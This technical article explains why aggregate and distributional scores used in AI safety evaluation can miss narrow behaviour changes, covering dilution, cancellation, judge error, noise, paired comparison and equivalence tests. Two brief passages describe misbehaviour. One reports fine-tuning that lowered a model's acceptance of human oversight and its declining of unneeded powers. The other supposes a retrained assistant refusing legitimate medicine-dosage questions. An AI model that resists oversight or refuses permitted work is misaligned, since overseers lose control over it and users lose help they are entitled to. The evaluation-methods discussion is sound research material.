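# Sensitivity of aggregate evaluation scores to targeted behaviour changes in generative models

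## What the scores measure and what it means for one to miss a change

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce text, images or other material on request. Developers and researchers usually judge them by summary scores. Some scores average the results of many test prompts, and others measure the distance between a large set of outputs and a reference set. Safety work often aims at a much narrower change, such as stopping a model from doing one particular thing. A summary score can stay almost the same even when that work succeeds.

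Suppose a company finds that its chat assistant tells people how to get prescription drugs without a prescription. The company retrains the assistant and runs its usual safety test of 1,000 prompts before and after. Only ten of the prompts, or 1%, are requests for this kind of help. The old assistant gave harmful answers to eight of the ten, and the new one gives none. The retraining eliminated the behaviour on these prompts, but the overall safety score, the share of all answers that count as safe, rises only from 96.0% to 96.8%, because eight answers are just 0.8% of the total.

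The *targeted behaviour* is the behaviour that someone sets out to change, which in the example is the advice about drugs. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a model or its use. Examples include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), filtering a model's inputs or outputs, steering (adjusting its internal signals while it runs) and unlearning (training meant to remove some knowledge or ability). *Concept erasure* changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity. *Prevalence* is the share of prompts in an evaluation on which the targeted behaviour can occur. In the example it is 1%, whether the assistant misbehaves on all ten of those prompts or on none.

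### Aggregate scores

An *aggregate score* combines results over many prompts, items or benchmarks into one number. Mean accuracy, the fraction of questions that a model gets right, is the most familiar. Safety evaluations add the refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, and the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts to draw out harmful output that succeed. All three are plain averages:

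$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $s_i$ is 1 if the event in question (a correct answer, a refusal, a successful attack) happens on prompt $i$, and 0 if it does not. Every prompt has the same weight, however grave the failure. What a good value is depends on the prompts: a high refusal rate is welcome on requests for harmful help and a fault on innocent ones.

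In safety work, each $s_i$ usually comes from a *judge*, a model or classifier that labels outputs, for instance as safe or unsafe. The judge's cut-off can hide a change before any scores are averaged. *SafeRoPE* (2026), which presents a method for keeping unsafe content out of generated images, counts an image as unsafe when the highest of its detector's scores exceeds 0.65. An image whose highest score fell from 0.95 to 0.70 would still count as unsafe. For this reason, *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), on benchmarks for self-driving cars, recommends that evaluators report the continuous measurements alongside the thresholded ones.

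A composite safety score goes a step further and adds up several scores, usually with weights. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), which deals with robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, gives an example from a benchmark named AgentSafe:

$$SS = \alpha \cdot s_{\text{percep}} + \beta \cdot s_{\text{plan}} + \gamma \cdot s_{\text{exec}}$$

The three terms score the safety of perception, planning and execution, and the Greek letters are their weights. The design is attractive because the separate terms show at which stage a failure began, but their weighted sum does not. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in planning and a loss of 0.1 in execution leave the sum unchanged.

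Gains and losses on different items can also cancel in an ordinary average. A *flip* is an item whose result changes between two models, from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Finding flips takes a *paired comparison*, in which both models answer the same prompts and the evaluator compares their results item by item. For pass-or-fail items, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the net change in the score as $F^+ - F^-$ and the instability of the items as $F^+ + F^-$, where $F^+$ is the share of items that flip to a pass and $F^-$ is the share that flip to a fail. In data from an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions, the median absolute net change over 32 model-benchmark pairs was 0.0068, while the median item instability was 0.0678, about ten times as large. This shows that item results can change much more than the average does, but it is not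 evidence about interventions, because the experiment changed the questions, not the models. Some of the changes may also come from randomness in the answers, so a count of flips needs a baseline from repeated runs of one model.

### Distributional scores

A *distributional score* is a single number that measures how far a set of outputs, or a model's output probabilities, is from a reference. It describes the outputs as a group, not whether each one is right or wrong.

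For images the standard choice is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares generated images with a reference set, usually of real photographs such as the COCO collection. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into 2,048 numbers, known as features. The evaluator then takes the mean and covariance of the features in each set, treats each set as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with that mean and covariance, and calculates the distance between the two clouds:

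$$FD = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,C_1 + \mathrm{Tr}\,C_2 - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{C_1 C_2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $C_1$ are the mean and covariance of the reference set, $m_2$ and $C_2$ are those of the generated set, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means a closer match. The general formula is the Fréchet distance, which *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet. The distance is also used for video and sound, with features from other networks.

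FID weighs some differences between pictures more heavily than others. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate directions in the feature space, using images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO as the reference. One direction accounted for 24.0% of the total, and it corresponded mainly to whether a picture shows one simple subject or a cluttered scene. A change in the content of a few images affects FID only to the extent that it shifts the mean or covariance of the features across the whole set.

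Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the same two sets without fitting Gaussians. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that gives the similarity of two items:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ come from the model and $y$ and $y'$ from the reference set. The value is large when items resemble others from their own set more than they resemble items from the other one. Such kernel methods repair particular faults of FID, as Lee and Kim grant, but they too yield one number that does not locate the difference.

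MAUVE compares text from a model with text by humans, roughly as FID does for images (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, *MAUVE*, 2021). A language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, an algorithm sorts the passages into clusters, and the evaluator counts how many human and machine passages fall into each. MAUVE then measures how far each of the two histograms lies from mixtures of both, and summarises the results as an area between 0 and 1, where 1 means the histograms are identical. The score reflects two kinds of error, producing text that humans would hardly write and failing to produce kinds of text that humans do write. A change that moves no passage to a different cluster leaves MAUVE unchanged. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that coarse clusters overstate the overlap between human and model text, and that the number of samples determines how fine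 the clusters can be, so MAUVE values from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

Perplexity is about prediction. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

and a low value means that the model $p$ found each token easy to predict from those before it. Two different scores go by the name. Test-set perplexity compares the model's probabilities with text that people wrote; it never looks at anything the model itself writes, as Pillutla and colleagues point out. Generative perplexity turns this round: a second language model reads what the first has produced. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026), which uses an older model, GPT-2 Large, as the reader, warns that both this score and MAUVE may improve while large errors in the distribution persist.

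The last of the group, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, has the model before the change as its reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a model gives to an output $x$. Evaluators average it over a set of prompts, so it too depends on which prompts they choose. The order of the two models matters as well. Written this way round, the divergence reacts strongly to outputs that the new model produces and the old one hardly ever would, and only weakly to outputs that have disappeared. The reverse order reacts strongly to disappearances, and becomes infinite if the new model gives zero probability to something that the old one could write. Since many safety interventions are supposed to take something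 away, a report that leaves out the direction leaves out a good deal.

As normally used, FID, MMD, MAUVE and perplexity measure a model's distance from an outside reference, not from the earlier version of the model. A model can therefore change while its score stays the same, just as two towns can each be 50 kilometres from the capital and 100 kilometres from each other.

### Sensitivity and its clinical counterpart

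The *sensitivity* of a score is how reliably it moves beyond noise when the targeted behaviour changes. This differs from the medical sense, which is the share of sick people a diagnostic test identifies. Sensitivity depends on both the score and the behaviour. For example, FID may change as soon as pictures become blurred, yet stay the same when a model can no longer depict a particular celebrity. Sensitivity also depends on the size of the change, because repeated runs of the same model give slightly different results and a small change can be hidden by that variation. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that an evaluation of a given size would usually detect. A score misses a change when the behaviour has changed but the score stays within its noise.

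Clinical researchers have long studied the same property, which they call responsiveness. The COSMIN guidelines, a consensus standard for studies of health questionnaires, define it as an instrument's ability to detect change over time in what it is meant to measure. Generic questionnaires cover health in general and often combine the answers into one index, while disease-specific questionnaires cover the problems caused by one condition.

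Generic health indices can give very different results for the same patients. Summerfield and Barton (2018), in *Sensitivity of EQ-5D-3L, HUI2, HUI3, and SF-6D to changes in speech reception*, tested 147 adults before and nine months after they received cochlear implants, devices that restore some hearing to people with little or none. The share of words the patients caught in recorded sentences rose from 3.8% to 56.1%. On scales where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, the HUI3 index, which includes a question about hearing, rose by 0.197. The EQ-5D-3L, which has no such question, rose by 0.040, and the SF-6D rose by a statistically insignificant 0.012.

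The SF-6D index combined opposing changes, an improvement in its mental-health item and a worsening in its pain item. The small rise in the EQ-5D-3L was associated with relief from tinnitus (ringing in the ears), not with better understanding of speech. The choice of questionnaire also affected whether the operation looked cost-effective, which it did by the HUI3 but not by the EQ-5D-3L or the SF-6D.

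Generic questionnaires usually miss only part of a change. Wiebe, Guyatt and colleagues (2003), in *Comparative responsiveness of generic and specific quality-of-life instruments*, compared the two kinds of questionnaire across 43 randomized trials. Where the treatment had an effect, the mean effect size was 0.57 on specific instruments and 0.39 on generic ones. A generic index registers change well when the treatment is powerful and affects much of what the index covers. Kang (2021), in *Assessing responsiveness of the EQ-5D-3L, the Oxford Hip Score*, found a standardized response of 1.1 on the EQ-5D-3L after hip replacement in more than 170,000 patients, against 1.8 on a hip questionnaire. A generic index can also be more responsive than a specific one. *The feasibility of implementing the ICHOM Standard Set*, a hospital study of joint replacement, found this at six weeks when comparing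 the generic index with a disease-specific knee questionnaire.

Generic measures also remain in use with good reason, because they allow comparisons between patient groups and between diseases, as *Validation of two generic patient-reported outcome measures* notes. A questionnaire about hips can't support those comparisons. An aggregate safety score similarly helps someone choose between two models.

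Researchers disagree about how to establish responsiveness. Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, argues that if the same patients complete two questionnaires at the same time, any difference in effect size must come from the questionnaires, and the one with the larger effect is more responsive. In a reply printed with the article, Mokkink and colleagues, who helped to write the guidelines, object that the larger effect may be an exaggeration. They add that an effect size of zero could mean either that the treatment did nothing or that the instrument is unresponsive, and the effect size alone is not enough to determine which. Their argument seems stronger. A flat safety score is ambiguous in the same way, because the model's behaviour may not have changed or the score may have missed the change. Resolving this requires separate evidence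 of whether the behaviour changed.

### Efficacy and preservation

What a flat score means also depends on how people use it. People read an *efficacy score* as evidence that the intervention changed the targeted behaviour, and a *preservation score* as evidence that it left everything else unchanged. The same number can play either role because the terms refer to how a score is used, not to its formula.

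If the company reads the retrained assistant's overall safety score for efficacy, it may conclude from the rise of 0.8 points that the retraining achieved next to nothing, and discard a repair that works. If it reads the score for preservation, the assistant seems reassuringly unchanged apart from the repair. But the assistant may now also refuse to explain the dosage printed on a packet of painkillers. If such questions make up another 1% of the test, or are missing from it, the score will barely register that loss either. A score too coarse to show that the repair worked can't rule out damage of the same size.

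Ideally, a preservation score does not react to the targeted behaviour at all. Its weakness is that it misses other narrow changes. Careful studies therefore test the targeted behaviour and preservation separately. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), on training an image generator to avoid unsafe content, tests the targeted behaviour with prompts that tend to elicit nudity, and preservation with 3,000 everyday prompts from COCO. The original model had an FID of 37.35. After three older erasure methods, the values were 38.10, 40.73 and 307.70. The jump to 307.70 shows that the model's general output has collapsed. A value of 38.10 is compatible with an undamaged model, but it does not show whether the nudity has gone. The study treats FID as an indicator of distribution shift, not as a direct measure of how good the pictures look.

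Other papers draw broader conclusions from a low FID. *SafeRoPE* treats it as evidence that its method preserves the generator's basic abilities. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety methods in image generators, treats it as a sign of minimal loss of visual quality, though the benchmark scores safety and remaining usefulness separately. Lee and Kim reject this kind of inference. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes more steps to produce each image, its images score better on ImageReward, which automatically rates the quality of single images, but their FID against COCO gets worse. A model could therefore match the original's FID and still produce worse individual images. Their evidence comes from changing the generator's settings, not from safety interventions, so it shows only that FID alone cannot rule out damage to an erased model.

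The company in the example could learn more from two *slices*, subsets of prompts chosen because they can elicit the targeted behaviour or a closely related one. In the first slice, the ten prompts about prescription drugs, harmful answers fall from eight to none, which is hard to attribute to chance even with so few prompts. A second slice of legitimate questions about medicines would show whether the assistant has started to refuse those too.

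## Why a score can stay still while behaviour changes

Suppose the company with the drug-advice problem enlarges its safety test to 10,000 prompts. As before, 1% of them are drug requests, which now makes 100. The old assistant answers 50% of those requests unsafely and the retrained one 10%. On the other 9,900 prompts both give unsafe answers 10% of the time. The old assistant's overall unsafe rate is therefore

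$$0.01 \times 50\% + 0.99 \times 10\% = 10.4\%$$

and the new one's is 10.0%. The retraining removed four-fifths of the targeted behaviour and moved the aggregate score by 0.4 percentage points.

A score can stay still while behaviour changes for several reasons, which call for different remedies. For example, a larger test helps when random noise hides the change, but not when the behaviour has no effect on the numbers used to calculate the score.

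### Dilution

The arithmetic in the example is that of any weighted average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the prevalence and $r$ the mean result on the targeted prompts. If results on all other prompts stay the same, then

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = \varepsilon\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

A score that runs from $a$ to $b$ can therefore move by at most $\varepsilon(b-a)$. At a prevalence of 1%, a percentage score can move by at most one point. Even if the company had eliminated the behaviour completely, the total would have fallen by only 0.5 points, because the old assistant misbehaved on only half of the targeted prompts.

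Whoever writes the test decides what share of the prompts are drug requests. If that share were 20%, the same retraining would lower the total by 8 points. Composite scores dilute the change further. If the safety test has a weight of one tenth, a fall of 0.4 points in its score lowers the composite by 0.04.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an example from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, the overall share of acceptable answers changed by −2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which is no clear evidence of a change. But the score for declining resources and powers that a task doesn't need fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting human oversight fell by about 16, a borderline result. Kaplan picked out these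 two scores after seeing the data, which tends to exaggerate an effect. With newly written questions, the first score fell by 12 points, which was still a clear drop.

### Squared distances

Distributional scores add a complication, because many of them square the difference. Suppose the old model's outputs follow a distribution $P$ and the new model's follow $Q$, and the two differ only in a component of weight $\varepsilon$:

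$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon A, \qquad Q = (1-\varepsilon)\,C + \varepsilon B$$

$C$ is what the models have in common, $A$ is the old behaviour and $B$ is whatever replaced it. A kernel implicitly turns each output into a vector, and MMD² is the squared distance between the average vectors of the two sets. The common part drops out of the difference between the averages, which leaves $\varepsilon$ times the difference between $A$ and $B$. Squaring then gives

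$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(A,B)$$

At a prevalence of 1%, the printed value is one ten-thousandth of the value that a comparison of the targeted outputs alone would give.

The mean term of the Fréchet distance behaves in the same way. If $\delta$ is the average feature vector of $B$ minus that of $A$, the term equals $\varepsilon^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The covariance terms usually shrink with $\varepsilon^2$ too. If the variance of a single feature rises from 1 to $1+\varepsilon c$, the feature contributes $(\sqrt{1+\varepsilon c}-1)^2$, or roughly $\varepsilon^2c^2/4$. The exception is a feature that did not vary before. If its variance rises from 0 to $\varepsilon c$, it contributes $\varepsilon c$, which is much larger for small $\varepsilon$. *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (Ackerman, Kour and Farchi, 2023) reports a simulation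 in which a tenth of the points in a data set were moved further and further away. FID rose slowly at first, as a squared distance should.

A tiny MMD² can still be detectable, because its random error is also tiny when the two distributions are nearly the same. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests (2023)* analyses samples in which a small share comes from a different distribution. In large samples, the power of its test, meaning the chance that it detects the difference, depends on that share multiplied by the square root of the sample size. A share ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many samples to detect, as with an ordinary average. In simulations in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application (2024)*, the smallest share that MMD could detect fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$ as the sample size $n$ grew. For a more specialised test, based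 on the ratio of the two probability densities, it fell almost as fast as $n^{-1}$, but only in the easiest of three settings.

In normal use FID compares a model with photographs, and the outcome then depends on where the photographs lie. Write $\mu_P$ for the old model's mean features, $\mu_R$ for those of the reference set, and $\mu_P + \varepsilon\delta$ for those of the new model. The mean term changes by

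$$2\varepsilon\,(\mu_P-\mu_R)\cdot\delta + \varepsilon^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Suppose the old mean lies 3 units from the reference, so the term is 9, and the intervention shifts the targeted 1% of outputs by 10 units. The term rises to 9.61 if those outputs move straight away from the reference and falls to 8.41 if they move straight towards it. If they move at right angles to the direction of the reference, the term becomes 9.01, and if the angle is very slightly smaller, it stays at exactly 9.

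The first part of the formula is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so comparing each model with an outside reference can show a larger change than comparing the two models directly, which would give 0.01 in this example. But whether the score rises or falls depends on the reference. If an image generator stops producing nudity, its output could move closer to one collection of photographs and further from another. Lee and Kim found that the extra sampling steps that raised FID against COCO lowered it against other reference sets.

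The KL divergence works differently when evaluators calculate it separately for each prompt and then average. If $D_T$ is the mean divergence on targeted prompts and $D_U$ the mean on all others,

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}} = \varepsilon D_T + (1-\varepsilon) D_U$$

Targeted prompts contribute $\varepsilon D_T$ to the average divergence, so their contribution is proportional to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$, and $D_T$ has no upper limit. In the worked example, if we count only whether an answer is safe or unsafe, the divergence of the new assistant from the old on a targeted prompt is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.37$, which contributes 0.0037 to the average. If the new assistant instead always gives a particular refusal that the old one would have given once in a million tries, the divergence on each targeted prompt is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$, and the contribution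 is 0.138.

So a drastic change on a few prompts can show up in the average KL divergence. Whether anyone notices depends on $D_U$, because retraining usually shifts the model's probabilities slightly everywhere. A background divergence of 0.01 per prompt would exceed the contribution of 0.0037, and the average doesn't show which prompts the divergence came from. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that averaging over every token, including those of the prompt, dilutes the divergence in the answer. With a prompt of 900 tokens and an answer of 100, the answer gets a tenth of the weight. They also describe a version that needs less storage because it keeps only the most likely tokens, and that caps the penalty for a token that drops out of that list. The cap keeps the result finite but makes it less sensitive to a behaviour that disappears.

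### Cancellation

Dilution describes the case where scores on the other prompts don't change. If some of those scores fall while scores on the targeted prompts rise, the total can stay the same no matter how common the targeted prompts are.

Let $\ell$ and $d$ be the numbers of items, out of $N$, that flip to a pass and to a fail. Nikolić and colleagues, in a study of compressed language models, write the net change, $(\ell-d)/N$, in terms of the total number of flips, $V=\ell+d$, and the share of flips that are improvements, $f=\ell/V$:

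$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

The score stays the same when no prompts flip between pass and fail, but also when thousands flip and half of the flips are improvements. This holds exactly for scores that count one pass or fail per prompt, but only approximately for benchmarks that average within categories and then across them.

In the worked example, the number of safe answers rises from 8,960 to 9,000, a net gain of 40. Exactly 40 answers may have changed, all from unsafe to safe. But if every answer is an independent draw with the stated probabilities, the expected number of flips is 936 from unsafe to safe and 896 the other way, a total of 1,832, of which 51.1% are improvements. The score is the same in both cases. If the retraining also turned 40 safe answers about, say, household chemicals into unsafe ones, the score would not move, even though the company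 had replaced one hazard with another.

Cancellation tends to be most complete where people most want to be reassured by an unchanged score. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, points out that the more alike two models are, the more completely their disagreements cancel. In published results comparing compressed models with their originals, he found that the share of items that flipped was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy.

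### What features and judges leave out

FID, MMD and MAUVE compare features of the outputs, not the outputs themselves. If an intervention replaces one output with another that has the same features, a score that uses only those features won't change. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because extracting the features has already removed the difference.

A score can also discard information that the features still contain. The Fréchet distance, for example, uses only their mean and covariance. Suppose one feature is −1 in half of the old model's pictures and +1 in the other half. In the new model's pictures, it is 0 in three-quarters, −2 in an eighth and +2 in an eighth. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the distance between them is zero, even though every new picture has a value that the old model never produced.

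MMD avoids this failure if its kernel is "characteristic", meaning that the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy (2016)* explains that characteristic kernels still differ in power on samples of limited size. The paper uses one part of the data to choose the kernel with the most power and another part to run the test, so that the choice does not bias the result.

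With an aggregate safety score the judge has a similar influence. Suppose the judge flags a share $t$ of truly unsafe answers and, by mistake, a share $w$ of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is $u$, the measured rate is $tu + w(1-u)$, and the measured change is

$$(t-w)\,(u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{old}})$$

One of Kaplan's classifiers flagged 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice and none of the correct ones. With that judge, the 40-point fall on the drug prompts would appear as about 31 points, and the fall in the total as 0.31 points. If a judge were no more likely to flag unsafe answers of this kind than safe ones, the scores would show no fall.

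Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same for both models, unless the change lies entirely within the judge's blind spots. The formula suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, because constant errors shrink a real change even though they can't create a false one. The errors may also differ between the two models. If retraining teaches the assistant to give the same advice in more cautious language, $t$ may fall, and the measured rate would then improve more than the behaviour does.

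### Floors and ceilings

An unsafe rate of 1% can't fall by more than one percentage point, so a test whose prompts rarely provoke the behaviour can show little improvement. Scores near the top of a scale likewise have little room to rise. When Kaplan had a second judge grade answers from 1 to 7, 97% of the answers from a comparison model, fine-tuned on correct medical advice, already had the highest mark.

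A common statistical model makes the loss of resolution more precise. Assume that a model has an underlying tendency $\eta$ towards safe answers, and that the probability of a safe answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. A small change $\Delta\eta$ in the tendency then moves the score by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta\eta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If $\eta$ falls by 1, a model's rate of safe answers drops to 27% if it started at 50%, but only to 97.3% if it started at 99%.

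Scores near the end of a scale are also less noisy, which makes up for part of the loss. With 30 questions per behaviour, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that started near 95%, but only changes of about 6.5 to 11 points in models that started lower. Random error is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and so is the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in $\eta$. That ratio is about five times lower at 99% than at 50%, so detecting the same change in $\eta$ takes about 25 times as many prompts.

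Targeted prompts have the same problem. Suppose the old assistant had given unsafe answers to only 2% of the drug requests and the new one to 0.4%, which is again a reduction by four-fifths. With 100 requests, the expected number of unsafe answers would fall from two to 0.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kaplan calculates that telling rates of 0.4% and 0.9% apart with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

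### Sampling noise and the minimum detectable effect

Even where a score does move, the movement has to stand out from random variation. The standard error, the usual size of that variation, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts. For the difference between two independent sets of answers it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives these formulas for language models by treating a test's prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts.

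In the worked example, the unsafe rate falls from 10.4% to 10.0% on 10,000 prompts. The standard error of the difference is 0.43 points, so the fall of 0.4 points is about 0.9 standard errors. Two assistants with the same unsafe rate would show a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

To calculate the minimum detectable effect, an evaluator first picks two error rates. The usual choice is a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and 80% power. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the minimum detectable effect is their sum:

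$$\Delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE = 2.8\,SE$$

For the company's test this is 1.2 points. Eliminating the targeted behaviour completely would lower the total by only 0.5 points, so the company could have known before running the test that it would probably not detect even a complete fix. Solving the formula for $n$ shows that detecting a fall of 0.4 points would take about 90,000 prompts per model.

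The change is much clearer on the 100 drug requests alone, where the fall is 40 points and the standard error is 5.8 points, a difference of nearly 7 standard errors. By the same formula, about 17 such prompts per model would have been enough, though the formula is rough with so few. Mixing in unrelated prompts shrinks the effect in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but leaves the noise per prompt at a similar level, so the number of prompts needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and quadruples when the prevalence is halved.

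The large mixed test is better at detecting a change that affects all kinds of prompts. If retraining lowered the unsafe rate from 10% to 9% on every kind, the difference would be 2.4 standard errors on the full set of 10,000 prompts, but 0.2 on a set of 100.

Internet companies face the same problem when they test a feature that few visitors encounter. Including the unaffected users dilutes the effect and increases the variance, as *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains. One remedy is to measure the effect among the affected users and multiply it by their share of the total. When 5% of users are affected, this cuts the variance of the overall estimate roughly twentyfold, according to *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and Salama-Manteau, 2021).

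For the assistant, the method converts a fall of 40 points, with a standard error of 5.8, into an overall fall of 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.058. The variance is 54 times smaller than in the plain comparison. But the method assumes that the intervention does not change the answers to any other prompts. That is reasonable for a filter that runs only on questions about medicines. Retraining changes the model itself and could affect any answer, so the assumption would need a separate check.

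These formulas understate the noise in several situations. One is when questions come in related groups, because each question then adds less information than an independent one. Miller found allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. If the 100 drug requests were really 20 requests in five wordings each, and the assistant treated all five alike, the difference would shrink from nearly 7 standard errors to about 3.

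Scores can vary between server instances even when the model and prompts stay the same. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between instances. In an experiment like that, a 0.4-point difference between models on different servers would not be trustworthy, even with a larger test.

Published comparisons are often less precise than people assume. *evalci (2026)* re-analysed a public ranking of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

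### What pairing adds

The calculations so far treat the two models' answers as unrelated. A paired comparison works with the difference on each prompt, so whatever makes a prompt hard or easy for both models drops out. For pass-or-fail results, its standard error depends on the flips:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(F^+ + F^-) - (F^+ - F^-)^2}{N}}$$

where $F^+$ and $F^-$ are again the shares of items that flip to a pass and to a fail. Items on which the models agree add nothing to the noise except through $N$.

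The company's gain from pairing therefore depends on how steady the assistants are on the 9,900 prompts that the retraining wasn't meant to affect. The table assumes that flips among those prompts are equally common in both directions. In the first three rows, 40 of the drug requests flip from unsafe to safe and none flip back. The last row assumes that the assistants' answers are independent of each other on every prompt.

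| Untargeted prompts that flip | Standard error of the total (points) | Fall of 0.4 points, in standard errors | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | 6.3 | about 2,000 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 2.6 | about 12,000 |
| 9% | 0.31 | 1.3 | about 46,000 |
| 18% (independent answers) | 0.43 | 0.9 | about 90,000 |

If nothing else changes, pairing makes the full test almost as informative as the targeted slice. In the last row, pairing adds nothing, because knowing which prompts drew an unsafe answer from the old assistant doesn't help predict which will draw one from the new assistant.

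Real comparisons tend to fall in between. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of a paired difference was about equal to that of a single model's result, which is half the unpaired variance. At that variance, the company would need about 46,000 prompts instead of 90,000. Two versions of one assistant may well agree more than Wang's pairs, and then pairing would help more.

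Wang also separates two sources of noise. Data noise comes from the choice of prompts, and prediction noise comes from the model's habit of answering the same prompt differently on different occasions. Repeating each prompt and averaging the results reduces prediction noise only. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable effect includes both:

$$\Delta_{\min} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}}$$

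Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each model's repeated answers to a prompt, and $K$ is the number of answers per prompt.

Pairing and averaging work best together. In Wang's example, two typical models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing or averaging, the difference between their scores must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

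In the worst row of the table, nearly all of the noise is prediction noise. With ten answers per prompt from each assistant, the 0.4-point fall would be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 0.9. The company would need no new prompts, but it would have to generate 100,000 answers per model, so averaging takes about as much computation here as the larger test. Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Lowering it alters the behaviour under test and can turn variation between repeated answers into variation between prompts, which averaging can't reduce.

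### When a flat score supports "no change"

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because a small test can miss a real one. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as some margin $m$, and the evaluator may claim equivalence only after rejecting that assumption in both directions. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation (2026)* describes the standard procedure, called "two one-sided tests" (TOST). The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies between $-m$ and $+m$.

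The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin makes almost any result "equivalent". Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence about compressed language models, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding (2026)* notes that a sensible margin also depends on the starting score. It uses a margin of two percentage points, the smallest difference its authors think could affect a decision to deploy a model. A loss of that size doubles the number of unsafe answers from a model that is safe 98% of the time, but increases the number by only about 7% for a model that is safe 70% of the time.

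Tests of significance and equivalence measure different things, so an effect can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within a set margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested what happens to safety scores when developers embed models in larger programs. One such arrangement, called ReAct, had a statistically significant effect that was equivalent to zero within two points. The effect was probably real, but too small to matter by the study's standard.

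The test must also be large enough. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single prompt and the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

prompts. Singh's published tables use 0.84 in place of 1.282. That would suit a test that could fail in only one direction. An equivalence test can fail at either end of the interval, so his sample sizes give a power of about 60%, not the 80% he states. The tables still show how quickly the cost rises, since halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts.

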